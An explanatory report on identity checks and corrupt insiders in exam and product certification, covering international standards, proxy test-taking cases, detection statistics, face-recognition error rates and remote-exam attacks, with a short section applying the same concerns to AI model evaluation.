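# Identity checks and protection against corrupted staff in independent testing, certification and AI evaluation

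## What are testing and certification bodies trusted to do, and who might corrupt them?

Testing measures a person, a product or a system against a stated requirement. Certification adds a signed statement that the requirement is met, from a certification body that is supposed to have no stake in the outcome. A lorry driver's licence, a welder's certificate, the safety mark on a kettle and a factory's certificate for its quality procedures all work this way. The people who rely on the certification did not watch the test, and most of them could not have judged it if they had. They trust that the body tested the right person or thing, and that nobody bribed the examiner.

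An accreditation body examines whether laboratories and certification bodies are competent and impartial, and formally recognises those that are. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), a world association of accreditors until 2026, said its members look at staff training and experience, equipment calibration, quality assurance and sampling. Accreditors also inspect one another. SECO's *The accreditation network*, a Swiss government explainer, describes how teams of international experts evaluate each accreditor's competence and independence. Accreditors that pass recognise one another's results, so a product tested in one country does not need a second test in another. Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI), formed in January 2026 by the merger of IAF and its counterpart for laboratories, is at the top of this system.

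Testing and certification have many layers of oversight, but the upper layers rarely check individual exams. An accreditor reads procedures and staff files and looks at a sample of the work, so a single false pass can get through a fully accredited body and leave no trace at the levels above it.

### The parties and what they want

The party under test is the candidate or, for a product, its maker. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the international standard for bodies that certify people, defines an examiner as a person competent to conduct and score an examination that calls for judgement. An invigilator (a proctor in American usage) supervises candidates but does not evaluate them. Inspectors, auditors and laboratory analysts do the examiner's job under other names. The standard's definition of "personnel" also includes contractors, volunteers, committee members and the staff of outside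 firms, any of whom could leak a question or alter a mark.

Their interests conflict. The candidate wants the certificate and may care less about the skill. The maker wants to sell by a certain date. The examiner should earn the same wage whether the candidate passes or fails, yet controls a result worth far more than a day's wage. The certification body wants customers, and where customers pay the fee and choose the body, it can lose business if it has a reputation for strictness. The payer may be the candidate, an employer, a training school or a government. *What is BS ISO/IEC 17024:2026* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, names employers, regulators and clients as those who gain confidence from the certificate. The wider public also relies on it, without paying for the test or seeing it.

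An examiner who thought only of money would take a bribe *b* whenever *b* > *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of discovery and *L* is the dollar value of the resulting lost pay, fines and prison time. With invented figures of $200,000 for *L* and 1 per cent for *p*, the examiner would accept any bribe above $2,000, which a candidate for a steady driving job might readily pay. If *p* rose to 10 per cent, the bribe would have to exceed $20,000. Most examiners do not reason like this, and many would refuse any bribe out of conscience or at the thought of an untrained driver in a 40-tonne lorry. The formula still helps to sort controls into those that raise *p*, such as repeat tests and good records, and those that raise *L*, such as decent pay and the threat of prosecution.

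### What the international standards require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish the standards that accreditors apply. Four of them matter most here.

| Standard | Bodies it covers | Edition in force, October 2026 | A rule aimed at insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of persons | 2026, with the 2012 edition still valid during a transition | The invigilator does not evaluate the candidate |
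| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | 2017 | The laboratory may not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its impartiality |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | 2012 | Someone who took no part in the evaluation makes the decision |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | 2015 | The auditors who visited the client do not decide on its certificate |

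ISO published the third edition of the persons standard in March 2026. Global ACI (2026) set a three-year transition ending on 31 March 2029, but IAS (2026), an American accreditor, gives the last day as 27 March 2029. IAS has assessed new applicants only against the new edition since 1 September 2026, but bodies it already accredits may choose either edition until the end of December. A body that misses the final deadline faces suspension, then cancellation if it does not comply within six months.

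The other standards are older. ISO (2012) confirmed the product standard at a review in 2024 and has since marked it for revision. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, is taking comments on the final draft until 28 October 2026. The change should be small, since the revision covers terminology, cross-references and some clauses common to the whole family of standards, according to JSA's *令和8年度 第2回ISO上層委員会 報告会* (2026), a briefing from the Japanese Standards Association. ISS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2015), the Serbian catalogue entry for the management systems standard, shows that a periodic review closed on 5 March 2026 and still lists the 2015 text as the published version. Standards.ie's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2017) lists the 2017 laboratory standard as the latest edition.

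The four standards have much in common on impartiality. ISO's standard for certifying persons defines it as objectivity about the body's activities, its process and the outcome, and gives "freedom from undue influence" and freedom from conflicts of interest as near equivalents. A certifier must manage threats to that objectivity. The standard has separate provisions on the certifier's finances and also on its ties to education or training, since a school that examines its own pupils has a reason to pass them. The management-system standard also bars anyone who has advised a client as a consultant from auditing that client for at least two years.

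Inspection bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17020, which also has a new edition in 2026. JSA reports that the standard now sorts these bodies into two classes of independence instead of three. Type A bodies are independent outsiders, and all others, such as an inspection department inside the firm that made the goods, are "non-A".

Security rules are most concrete in the certification of people. Under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, a certifier must confirm each candidate's identity, keep unauthorised aids out of the room, have candidates sign a non-disclosure agreement and monitor results for signs of cheating. PJLA's *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons*, a webinar notice from another accreditor, lists remote invigilation, data security and stronger impartiality requirements among the 2026 changes. The new edition also has a clause on artificial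 intelligence in the certification process. AI may invigilate if it meets the standard's other requirements, and Global ACI expects certifiers to validate these tools' output and keep human oversight of them.

These requirements list the measures a body must have in place. Accreditation is evidence that the body has them, which is weaker than evidence that they catch anyone.

### Two ways for a test to go wrong

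A certificate can be false even when the examiner is honest and the result is accurate, because the examiner tested the wrong person or thing. A proxy test-taker, who sits a test in another person's name and usually for pay, can use a borrowed identity document to take and pass a driving test. A manufacturer can send the laboratory a hand-built sample that differs from what comes off the production line.

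An examiner can also test the right candidate but corruptly report a result that the candidate did not earn, in which case the identity records are still in order.

Identity fraud and compromised insiders require mostly different remedies. An accurate face scanner won't stop an examiner from passing everyone from one driving school, and an honest examiner can still be fooled by a good forgery. The two failures can also occur together, as when someone pays a proctor to ignore a stand-in taking the test. Leaked questions don't fit neatly into either category, because the candidate is genuine and the marking is fair, but the score measures memory. They fit best with compromised insiders because a leak often starts with someone who had legitimate access to the paper, though candidates can also photograph or memorise questions without inside help.

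"Compromised" covers four different conditions, and the person concerned behaves differently in each.

- Bribery is an exchange: money, goods or a favour for a result. Both sides gain and both have reason to keep quiet, so there is seldom a complaint to investigate.
- Coercion replaces the payment with a threat, to the examiner's family, say, or to expose an old debt. The examiner is a victim and might report it, if there is somewhere safe to do so.
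- Deception leaves the examiner honest and misinformed. A caller who claims to be from head office asks for tomorrow's paper, or a forged passport passes at the desk.
- Capture is favour without a bribe. The examiner has tested the same firm's products for nine years, likes its engineers, perhaps hopes to work there, and has come to share its view of what counts as a minor defect.

Capture is the hardest of these to prove. A captured examiner may have received no payments or threats and made no false entries, so the only evidence may be a long run of borderline decisions that all went the same way. A rule against gifts does little to prevent this. Rules on who chooses the examiner, how long the examiner works with the same organization and where the examiner may work next are more likely to work.

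### One driving test, from booking to licence

An agency that tests applicants for heavy lorry licences may never have sought accreditation under any ISO standard, but the steps are much the same everywhere. Five controls recur: identity checks, separation of duties, rotation, back-checks and records.

When the candidate books her driving test, someone could submit a false name or a forged medical certificate, so the agency checks both against the issuer's own records instead of trusting the paper. A less obvious risk is that if her driving school can choose the slot, it can choose the examiner, and a corrupt arrangement needs a particular examiner at a particular time. Rotation, meaning that the agency moves examiners between sites or candidates on a schedule or at random, stops the school from choosing the examiner this way, provided nobody outside the agency learns the assignment in time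 to use it.

On the day of the test, a stand-in could arrive in the candidate's place. To prevent this, a clerk compares the candidate's face with her document and the photograph on file, and takes a new picture to keep with the result. If the road examiner also checks identity, one bribe can corrupt both the identity check and the test result. With a separate clerk, the briber has to find two willing people, either of whom may reveal the scheme. Small organisations struggle with this separation of duties. IAF noted that accredited bodies can be as small as a sole trader, who has nobody to share the duties with.

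The candidate takes the theory paper next. Someone may have sold her the questions, she may be wearing an earpiece, or she may swap seats with a friend after the identity check. To guard against this, the computer draws each paper from a large bank of questions, a proctor watches the room, and staff check faces again after any break to catch a swap.

The vehicle needs to be identified as well as the candidate. A candidate who wants the heaviest class of licence could take the test in a lighter lorry while a dishonest examiner records the heavier class. A photograph of the number plate and the weight plate, stored with the score sheet, would let others check the recorded class later.

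An examiner has the most freedom in the road test. He can ignore a missed mirror check, cut the route short, or fill in the sheet for a drive that never took place. A location log and a camera in the cab will expose a faked drive, but they are much less useful against generous marking, because two honest examiners may score the same junction differently. To catch generous marking, the agency needs a back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the test. A second examiner can score from the back seat, or the agency can recall a sample of drivers who recently passed and test them again. One driver failing the back-check proves little, since people have bad days, but the agency has a case against an examiner if most of the drivers he passed fail it.

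After the driving test, the score goes to the licensing office, where a clerk with access to the database could change a fail to a pass even if the examiner was honest. To guard against this, the agency needs an audit trail, a record of who did what and when that is complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct the test. If score sheets or recordings are carried on paper or disk, the agency also needs a chain of custody, a record of each person and place that held them, in order. Both lose most of their value if the clerk who can change a score can also edit the log.

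Finally, an officer who met neither the candidate nor the examiner decides whether to issue the licence. That officer can compare the photo from the test centre with the one about to go on the card, and can check the number of licences against the number of recorded tests. A month with 412 licences and 409 recorded tests needs an explanation. The agency also needs the power to withdraw a licence later, because otherwise the driver will still be licensed after a back-check exposes a fraud.

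### The same parts in an AI evaluation

AI evaluation also has a maker, an examiner and a public that relies on the result, so it can fail in the same two ways. The evaluator has to know which model it is testing, down to the checkpoint (a version saved at one point in training), because a developer could serve a different model under the same name. The evaluator's own staff hold accounts and confidential material, and some may hope for a job at the company whose model they are testing. The private test questions, called the holdout set, also need guarding, because a developer that obtains them can train on them, and the score then measures recall. Formal rules are at an early stage. JSA lists ISO/IEC 42006:2025, for bodies that audit a company's AI management system, and a companion guide to AI assessment schemes, which is still in development. An audit of a management system covers how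 a company runs its AI work, so a company could pass one without any outsider having tested the model it is about to release. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, deals directly with evaluators' access and independence.

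## How do people get someone else to take their test?

The simplest kind of proxy testing is a favour, in which a friend who knows the subject takes the test using the candidate's identity documents. A sitter who charges money has a reason to do it again for strangers. An organiser can make it a business by advertising for customers, recruiting several sitters and giving them forged documents. Sometimes the test centre provides the sitter, and the staff who should stop the impostor let him in. Bribed test administrators played a similar role in the US college admissions scandal.

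### Friends and freelance sitters

In September 2011, police on Long Island, New York, arrested a 19-year-old graduate of Great Neck North High School. Prosecutors charged him with taking as much as $3,600 to sit the SAT, a college entrance exam, for as many as 15 students, according to Newsday's *SAT security reforms to be announced*. A transcript of the New York State Senate's *Public Hearing* (2012) records that the Nassau County district attorney, Kathleen Rice, then uncovered nine more students who had paid someone to take the test for them between 2008 and 2011. Arrests reached 20 in total. The sitters were exposed by a criminal investigation, some of them years after the exam.

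Candidates already had to show identification on arrival, according to Newser's *SAT Tightens Security Against Cheaters*, but the proctor had no photograph from the testing company to compare it with. Education Week (2012) reported that Rice said a male student had allegedly once taken the SAT for a female student. The companies behind the SAT and the ACT at first resisted new rules, citing the expense and a lack of evidence that cheating was widespread, according to Newsday's editorial *Better security for the SATs*. The second argument was weak, because a company that does not compare faces with photographs will find few impostors.

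Both companies gave in, and from autumn 2012 candidates had to send in a photograph when they registered. They also had to give their high school, date of birth and gender, and the companies printed the last two on the test-site roster, Newsday reported. A proctor could now compare the person at the desk with a picture sent weeks earlier. A candidate could still send in the stand-in's photograph, and someone who knows the candidate, such as a teacher, would have to see the picture to notice.

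Officials from ACT and from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which administers the SAT, later said that impersonation incidents had halved under the new procedure (Adams, 2015, *ACT, SAT Security Measures Found to Deter Cheaters*). Although this is the testing companies' own figure, it is encouraging. A better check should catch a larger share of impostors, so a falling count suggests that fewer people were trying. But the count would also fall if the remaining impostors had become harder to spot.

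Freelance sitters also take British driving tests. In January 2026 staff at a theory test centre in Hertford noticed that a candidate did not look like the photograph on his driving licence, and police arrested him. He admitted 14 counts of fraud at centres in Hertfordshire and elsewhere, and a judge jailed him for two and a half years, Hertfordshire Constabulary reported. Another man was sentenced to eight months in June 2025 for impersonating theory test candidates 12 times. The court heard that impersonators could earn up to £2,000 for passing a test, according to The Independent's *The bizarre ways learners are cheating on driving tests as cases spike*. Parpworth (2026) explained in *Driven to deceit?* that prosecutors treat impersonation as fraud by false representation and that even first offenders often go to prison.

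The official fee is a small fraction of that price. A weekday practical car test costs £62, but learners waited an average of 22 weeks for one in September 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025). A learner with a 30 per cent chance of passing would need about three attempts on average, which would take well over a year at 22 weeks each. A guaranteed pass could therefore be worth a lot to someone who needs to drive for work.

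The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests in Great Britain, counts the impersonations it intercepts. *Driving Tests* (Lightwood, 2025), a parliamentary answer from a transport minister, gives its figures for practical tests.

| Year to 30 September | Practical-test impersonations intercepted |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 |
| 2022 | 146 |
| 2023 | 442 |
| 2024 | 388 |
| 2025 | 647 |

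The count includes tests that staff stopped on the day and licences that the authorities revoked when evidence emerged later. The zero for 2021 probably reflects record-keeping, since DVSA put practical-test cases into a general impersonation total until that year. The Independent reported 1,084 theory-test impersonations in the year to September 2025. DVSA said that 96 people faced prosecution in 2024–25 for impersonation or other cheating. One prosecution can cover several incidents, so the numbers of prosecutions and interceptions are not comparable.

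Examiners have always had to check a candidate's licence. DVSA now gives practical examiners an enlarged copy of the licence photograph through the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, so they no longer have to rely on the small one on the card. DVSA also investigates patterns across test centres. Lightwood explained that staff would soon recognise a sitter who kept returning to one centre, so DVSA uses other data, such as details of the car, to track suspects around the country.

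### Rings with forged documents

A ring can use several impostors at many test centres. The best-documented ring took more than 590 exams for paying customers between September 1999 and May 2003, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Metro-Area Resident Sentenced to 30 Months for Fraud* (2005). The exams were the GMAT (for business schools), the GRE (for other graduate study) and the TOEFL (a test of English). The Justice Department's account is based on a statement of facts that the defendant agreed to in court, though press accounts often describe all the exams as GMATs and give slightly different dates.

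The ring posed as a tutoring business and advertised in the World Journal newspaper. It charged about $3,000 and guaranteed a particular score. The organisers registered the customer, booked an impostor for the exam and gave the impostor a false identity document or a forged passport. One organiser, Zhigang Cao, was involved in about 113 exams that brought in $282,500, or $2,500 each. At that average, the whole ring would have earned nearly $1.5 million. Cao shared the profits with his impostors and also sat exams himself.

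Another member, Lu Xu, took tests in cities from Toronto to Miami, sometimes wearing a bad wig and using a woman's name. He typically scored about 750 out of 800 on the GMAT, according to Poets&Quants' *He Conquered The GMAT & Went To Jail For It* (2014), a profile that draws partly on Xu's own account.

The test centres checked identity, but the ring's forgeries passed. No control linked one sitting to the next, so the same man could return under a new name. Investigators later used photographs to identify Cao in about 45 exams, which suggests that the evidence was already on file before anyone put it together. The Justice Department credited a joint investigation by the FBI, the postal inspectors and federal prosecutors, but did not say what prompted it.

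The Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), which owns the GMAT, responded with biometrics. Pearson VUE, which delivers the exam, introduced digital fingerprinting around 2006 and later replaced it with palm vein scans. A fingerprint addresses the weakness that the ring had exploited, because it stays the same when the name on the passport changes. Xu claims that he recommended fingerprinting to GMAC's president, who had visited him in prison. According to Poets&Quants, GMAC denies that this meeting took place but acknowledges that its general counsel visited him.

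Impostors continued to use forged passports. In 2015 federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh announced a 35-count indictment that included conspiracy and counterfeiting foreign passports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fifteen Chinese Nationals Charged in Fraud Scheme* (2015). Impostors had used the passports to sit the SAT, GRE and TOEFL, mostly in western Pennsylvania, according to *15 Chinese nationals charged in passport, test taking fraud schemes*, a notice from the US immigration enforcement agency ICE. In 2019 prosecutors charged six people over at least 19 TOEFL sittings in California. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the alleged organiser had paid his impostors only $400 a test, although they had to present the fake passports at the desk themselves.

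Remote exams let a ring of paid test-takers work without anyone travelling. In March 2022, GMAC cancelled the GMAT scores of more than 100 people, citing "overwhelming evidence" from its forensic tools (GMAC, 2022). Police said customers had paid between $4,000 and $20,000 for a member of an online syndicate to take the test, according to Poets&Quants' *A Major GMAT Cheating Scandal Raises More Concerns About The Test* (2022). Some of the scores reached 780.

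Sitters now advertise openly. Niamh Pierce, head of research at the Assessment Security Research Group, examined a website that offers impersonation for exams including the GMAT and the LSAT, the American law school admission test. *The professionalisation of cheating should alarm every awarding body* (Pierce, 2026) reports that prices start in the thousands of dollars for online sittings and at $20,000 for sittings in person. The higher price may cover travel, documents and the sitter's risk of arrest. An advertised price is not proof that anyone has paid it, however, and some of these sites may take the money and disappear.

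### When suspicion falls on the test centre

Nurses and midwives who trained abroad must pass two tests to join the register of the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), the UK regulator. They usually take a computer-based test of numeracy and clinical knowledge in their home country, then a practical exam in the UK. On 16 March 2023 Pearson VUE, which runs the computer-based test, alerted the NMC to unusual data from Yunnik Technologies, a test centre in Ibadan, Nigeria, according to an appeal decision (NMC, 2025).

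Pearson VUE found no sign of a system error or a cyber-attack, and said the data pointed to one or more proxy testers at the centre. An independent analyst then found that Yunnik candidates had taken significantly less time to pass than candidates elsewhere in Nigeria and around the world, according to NMC's *The action we're taking following concerns about the Yunnik test centre* (2023). A proxy who sits the same kind of test day after day would probably finish quickly.

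The regulator judged that 717 of 1,955 Yunnik candidates, or 37 per cent, had probably obtained their results by fraud. They included 48 of the 515 already on its register and 669 of the 1,440 whose applications were still open, so the rate was about five times as high among applicants. The regulator did not explain the difference. People on the register are likely to have taken the test earlier, so the practice may have grown over time.

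Identity checks at the centre either failed or did not take place. The 2023 announcement left open whether staff had brought in the stand-ins. The evidence came from timing data that Pearson VUE could read remotely. The practical exam in the UK was another safeguard, because everyone on the register had passed it and a stand-in in Ibadan could not have taken it for them.

The NMC declared every computer-based result from Yunnik invalid. It offered all the candidates up to three resits, with Pearson VUE paying the fees, and sent people on the register whom it suspected of fraud to an independent panel. Another 1,238 people whom it did not accuse of anything also had to pass again. That was hard on those who had taken the test honestly, but the NMC could not reliably tell which results were genuine.

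Many of the accused deny cheating. In 2024, more than 100 Nigerian nurses asked the Health Secretary to help correct what they called a significant injustice, according to Legalbrief's *Nigerian nurses slam council test cheating claims* (2024). Individual hearings have continued for years, and one panel dismissed an applicant's appeal in December 2025. At another appeal in July 2026, the regulator's advocate asked to use other candidates' written admissions, arguing that calling them as witnesses was impractical with more than 700 people's cases, NMC (2026) records. In an August case, the regulator relied on a Pearson VUE misconduct specialist, who had concluded from rapid completion times and other signs that proxy testing was likely, according to NMC (2026). Fast times across a whole centre are stronger evidence against the centre than against any one candidate, because some honest people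 finish quickly. The British TOEIC affair, over an English test used for visas, raised a similar problem of how to get from suspicion of a whole group to proof against individuals.

### How common is impersonation?

The National Audit Office put practical car tests in Britain at 1.83 million in 2024–25, so 647 interceptions is about one in 2,800. DVSA reported 3.3 million theory tests in 2025–26, so 1,084 impersonations is about one in 3,000. The twelve-month periods do not quite match. More importantly, DVSA can only count the attempts it discovers.

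The official count is the number of impersonation attempts multiplied by the share that the checks catch. The 647 interceptions could mean about 1,300 attempts if half were caught, or about 13,000 if one in twenty was caught. Interceptions on practical tests rose by 67 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but a rise in the detection rate from 6 to 10 per cent would have produced the same increase with no change in the number of attempts. DVSA attributes the increase in cheating cases to both more cheating and better detection.

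Repeat sitters give a rough idea of *d*. If every sitting carries the same chance of discovery, a sitter will be caught on average once in every 1/*d* sittings. Suppose that the man arrested in Hertford had sat 14 tests and that staff stopped only the last. His record would suggest a *d* of about 7 per cent. If that rate held for all theory tests, 1,084 detections would mean about 15,000 attempts, or one test in 220. One man's record is a very weak basis for a national estimate. Prolific sitters are more likely to make the news than people caught at their first attempt, which makes detection look rarer than it is. Sitters who have never been caught are missing too, which makes detection look more common than it is.

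Other cases show how much cheating can go undetected. Rice believed that about 50 students had taken part in the Long Island scheme, but had enough evidence to arrest only 20, the Portland Press Herald reported. A scheme in Liverpool might never have been discovered if a university lecturer had not run a routine forensic check in 2023 on a drive that held one student's coursework. He found spreadsheets with other students' names, deadlines and login details. Prosecutors said that a single tutor had fraudulently helped 124 students by doing coursework and sitting online tests in their names, according to International Business Times UK's *Amazon Driver's Illegal Side Hustle Raked in £2.4 Million*.

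Confirmed cases are therefore a lower bound on the true number. The count of suspected cases could be too high or too low. The 717 in Ibadan may include honest candidates who worked fast and leave out customers whose stand-in worked at an ordinary pace.

A random sample would give a better estimate. An agency that photographed everyone on test day could later pick certificate holders at random, meet them in person and compare their faces with the pictures. If it checked 3,000 people properly and found no impostors, it could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of its certificates had gone to someone who sent a stand-in.

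## How does an identity check work, and how often does it fail?

An identity check at an exam has to establish that the named candidate exists, that the document is genuine, and that it belongs to the person at the desk. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out these steps, known as identity proofing, and puts numerical limits on the errors. NIST wrote the guidelines for online government services. Exam bodies don't have to follow them, but they are a good benchmark for a careful check.

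### From a name to a face

In the first step, which NIST calls resolution, the checker collects enough information to single out one person. Several people may share a name and date of birth, so NIST also requires a government identifier, such as a passport number.

In the next step, validation, the checker looks for signs of tampering and compares the details with the issuer's records, or with a source that draws on them. NIST also requires a search of death records, to prevent anyone from enrolling under a dead person's identity.

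Some documents are much harder to forge than others. NIST's highest grade of evidence carries a digital signature that software can verify, like the one on a passport's chip. A forger can copy the look of a passport but can't produce a valid signature without the issuing country's secret key. Software that inspects only a picture of the document is much weaker. NIST allows such software to pass up to 10 per cent of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10 per cent of genuine ones.

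The last step, verification, ties the document to the person present. NIST allows the applicant to return a code sent to a phone or postal address, log in to an existing account such as a bank's, report the amount of a tiny payment, or have someone compare his or her face with the photograph. It forbids verification by personal questions, such as the name of a first school.

Most of these methods assume that an impostor is using someone's identity without their consent. In proxy testing, the candidate hires the impostor to take the exam for her, so she will lend him her passport, read out the code on her phone and give him the answers to her security questions. A code therefore proves almost nothing in an exam, and the check has to compare the physical features of the person present with a record of the candidate's.

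The record a candidate is checked against must come from a source the candidate does not control. If an impostor brings a forged passport showing their own face, even a perfect comparison will find a match. British driving examiners now get the licence photograph from the licensing agency, which prevents this as long as the agency photographed the right person.

Either a person or a machine can compare the faces. NIST requires staff who do this to be trained and to pass an assessment every year. The training must cover relatives, twins and other people who look alike, since a ring can choose a sitter who resembles the customer.

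### Checking again after the door

An identity check on arrival does not prove that the same person returns after a break or comes to a resit. Pearson VUE scans the veins in each candidate's palm with near-infrared light on arrival and again after every break, according to its *Palm vein pattern recognition* (2019). Passports don't contain palm-vein patterns, so the first scan can't show that the right person has come. Comparing it with later scans can reveal that someone else has taken the candidate's place during the exam, or that the same person has returned under another name.

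Pearson VUE describes palm scanning as much more accurate than fingerprinting and virtually impossible to forge. These are a seller's claims, given without error rates, so they can't be compared with the face recognition results below. Pearson's *Security*, a page about its PTE English test, says the company sends undercover test takers to its centres. Such visits could provide better evidence by measuring how often staff catch impostors. If a company sent 100 pretend impostors and staff stopped 60, the estimated detection rate would be 60%. Official counts of impersonation don't provide that rate. NIST recommends independent tests of this kind for fraud controls in general.

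ETS begins checking identity at registration. TOEFL and GRE candidates use a phone to read the chip in their identity document and take a selfie, and ETS compares the person who appears on test day with that record, according to Entrust's *ETS Strengthens Test Integrity and Reduces Identity Fraud with Advanced Identity Verification*. Entrust supplies the system, and its account contains no error rates.

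### How a machine compares faces

Face-recognition software turns a photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. It then compares two templates and produces a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software reports a match when the score reaches it.

In one-to-one matching, the software compares the candidate's face with a single record to test a claimed identity. In one-to-many matching, it searches a database to see whether the face is already there, perhaps under a different name.

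A one-to-one system has two error rates. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that score below the threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above it. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. In an invented example, a system with a threshold of 60 might turn away 2 honest candidates in 1,000 and admit 1 stranger in 1,000. With a threshold of 70, it might turn away 10 honest candidates in 1,000 but admit only 1 stranger in 100,000.

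The scores are not probabilities. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, slides last updated in December 2025, each developer uses its own scale, and thresholds often change between versions of the same product. An exam body that updates its software may therefore have to set the threshold again.

For one-to-one checks, NIST's guidelines allow a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100. NIST also continually tests commercial algorithms on large sets of real photographs. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises the results as of October 2026, with one algorithm from each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology sells one of the higher-ranked algorithms, but the figures below are for the best algorithm and the median.

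| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa portrait and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with the head at least 45 degrees further round in one picture | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two police mugshots taken at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Border photograph and unattended kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

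Poor photographs affected accuracy much more than twelve years of ageing, which made little difference. The kiosk cameras had no operator, so many pictures show the face from a bad angle or cut part of it off. A test centre where a clerk lines up the shot should do about as well as the visa and border test, and perhaps better, because an exam can tolerate a higher false match rate than one in a million. Results for a candidate using a laptop in a dim bedroom may be closer to those from the kiosk.

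Accuracy also depends on the product. Entrust's latest algorithm ranked 178th in the visa and border test in January 2026, up from 289th for the previous version, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. ETS may not use that version, but an exam body that quotes the best result in the table should make sure it has bought the algorithm that achieved it.

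A false match rate also understates the risk from a chosen impostor. The tests pair up strangers, while a customer can hire a cousin.

### Six hundred flags for a hundred impostors

Suppose 100,000 candidates sit an exam and 100 of them are impostors. The software flags every impostor, but its false non-match rate of 0.5 per cent means it also flags about 500 of the 99,900 honest candidates. Staff then face about 600 flags, of which only one in six is correct.

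This happens because honest candidates outnumber impostors by almost 1,000 to 1, so even a system that correctly passes 99.5 per cent of honest people produces mostly false alarms. If impostors were as rare as the detected cases in British driving tests, about 1 in 3,000, there would be 33 of them and one flag in 16 would be right. With the original ratio of almost 1,000 to 1 and the median kiosk rate of 13.17 per cent, staff would have to clear more than 13,000 honest people, and one flag in about 130 would be right.

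The example assumes the best case for the software, in which every impostor's face differs from the reference photograph. If 60 of the 100 impostors carried forged passports with their own photographs, the software would flag only the other 40, and about one flag in 14 would be correct.

A flag therefore justifies a second check, but is a poor reason to throw anyone out. The second check helps most when it has different weaknesses from the first. Retaking the photograph in the same bad light will probably repeat the error. A trained member of staff using another document might clear 98 per cent of the flagged honest candidates, leaving 10 of them and the 100 impostors. If the second check missed no impostors, 10 out of every 11 remaining suspicions would be correct.

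### Searching for one face among a million

A one-to-many search compares a candidate's face with the faces of everyone who has sat the exam before. Unlike one-to-one matching, it can find a professional sitter who returns each month with a new forged passport, as the members of the GMAT ring did.

False hits increase with the number of comparisons. If the software compares one face with a million others at a false match rate of one in a million, it will produce one false hit on average. Some searches will produce two or three and others none, so an honest newcomer has about a 63 per cent chance of matching at least one stranger. If all 100,000 candidates went through this search, staff would have about 100,000 false hits to examine.

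NIST's guidelines allow a false hit in at most 1 of every 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database. With a million faces on file, meeting this limit would require a false match rate of one in a billion if the system compared the new face with each stored face separately. Some products search differently and produce fewer false hits than this calculation predicts, so NIST advises buyers to test one-to-many systems separately. It also forbids organisations from refusing to enrol someone because of a search result until a person has reviewed that result.

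An exam body can also search a smaller list of known or suspected sitters. With 2,000 people on the list and a false match rate of one in a million, checking 100,000 candidates would produce about 200 false matches, which a small team could review. But the list won't include sitters whom nobody has suspected yet.

### Who bears the errors

Both kinds of error are more common for some groups of people than for others, for different reasons. False non-matches depend heavily on the photograph. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of poor lighting, which can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short person. A test centre can reduce both problems with a lamp and a movable camera.

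False match rates differ between demographic groups even when the pictures are excellent. One cause is that developers' training data contains too few of some kinds of faces. Across leading algorithms, NIST generally finds more false matches among women, Asian and African people, the old, and the very young. False match rates differ between groups much more than false non-match rates do. At one fixed threshold, one algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Other algorithms do much better.

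In a one-to-one check, a high false match rate mostly helps cheats, since a sitter from the affected group is more likely to pass as a customer from the same group. In a one-to-many search, it harms honest people by wrongly matching them to someone on file. NIST gives the example of a hypothetical database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men. A woman who is not in the database has about an 18 per cent chance of a false match, compared with less than 1 per cent for a man who is not in it.

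Under the guidelines, no group's error rate may be more than 25 per cent higher than the overall rate. If the overall false non-match rate is 0.6 per cent, no group's may exceed 0.75 per cent. NIST also advises operators to base the threshold on the group with the most false matches. This protects that group in one-to-many searches, but the stricter threshold makes the software reject more genuine pairs in every group.

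### Exams taken at home

In a remote exam, the candidate provides the camera, the computer and the room, so they could fake any part of what the proctor sees.

A presentation attack shows something false to a real camera, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video playing on another screen. The usual defence is a liveness test, which looks for signs of a living person in front of the camera. Some liveness tests require the person to turn or blink, while others only analyse the picture. NIST requires the defence to let through fewer than 7 per cent of these attacks. At a rate of 7 per cent, someone who tried ten different fakes would have about an even chance of getting one past, if each attempt were independent. The number of attempts therefore needs a limit too.

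An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds false video into the computer or the connection. The video can be a deepfake, AI-generated footage that puts the candidate's face on the person taking the test. Comparing faces does not protect against this, because the deepfake is made to match the candidate. A liveness test makes such a fake harder to pass off but does not rule it out.

To defend against injection, NIST requires software to check for virtual cameras and tampered devices and to examine the video for traces of manipulation. Any staff member on the call must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the candidate to pass an object in front of their face, which some deepfakes handle badly. NIST also recommends that the device prove cryptographically that the picture came from a real camera. It concedes that liveness tests and live capture of documents cannot stop every injection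 attack.

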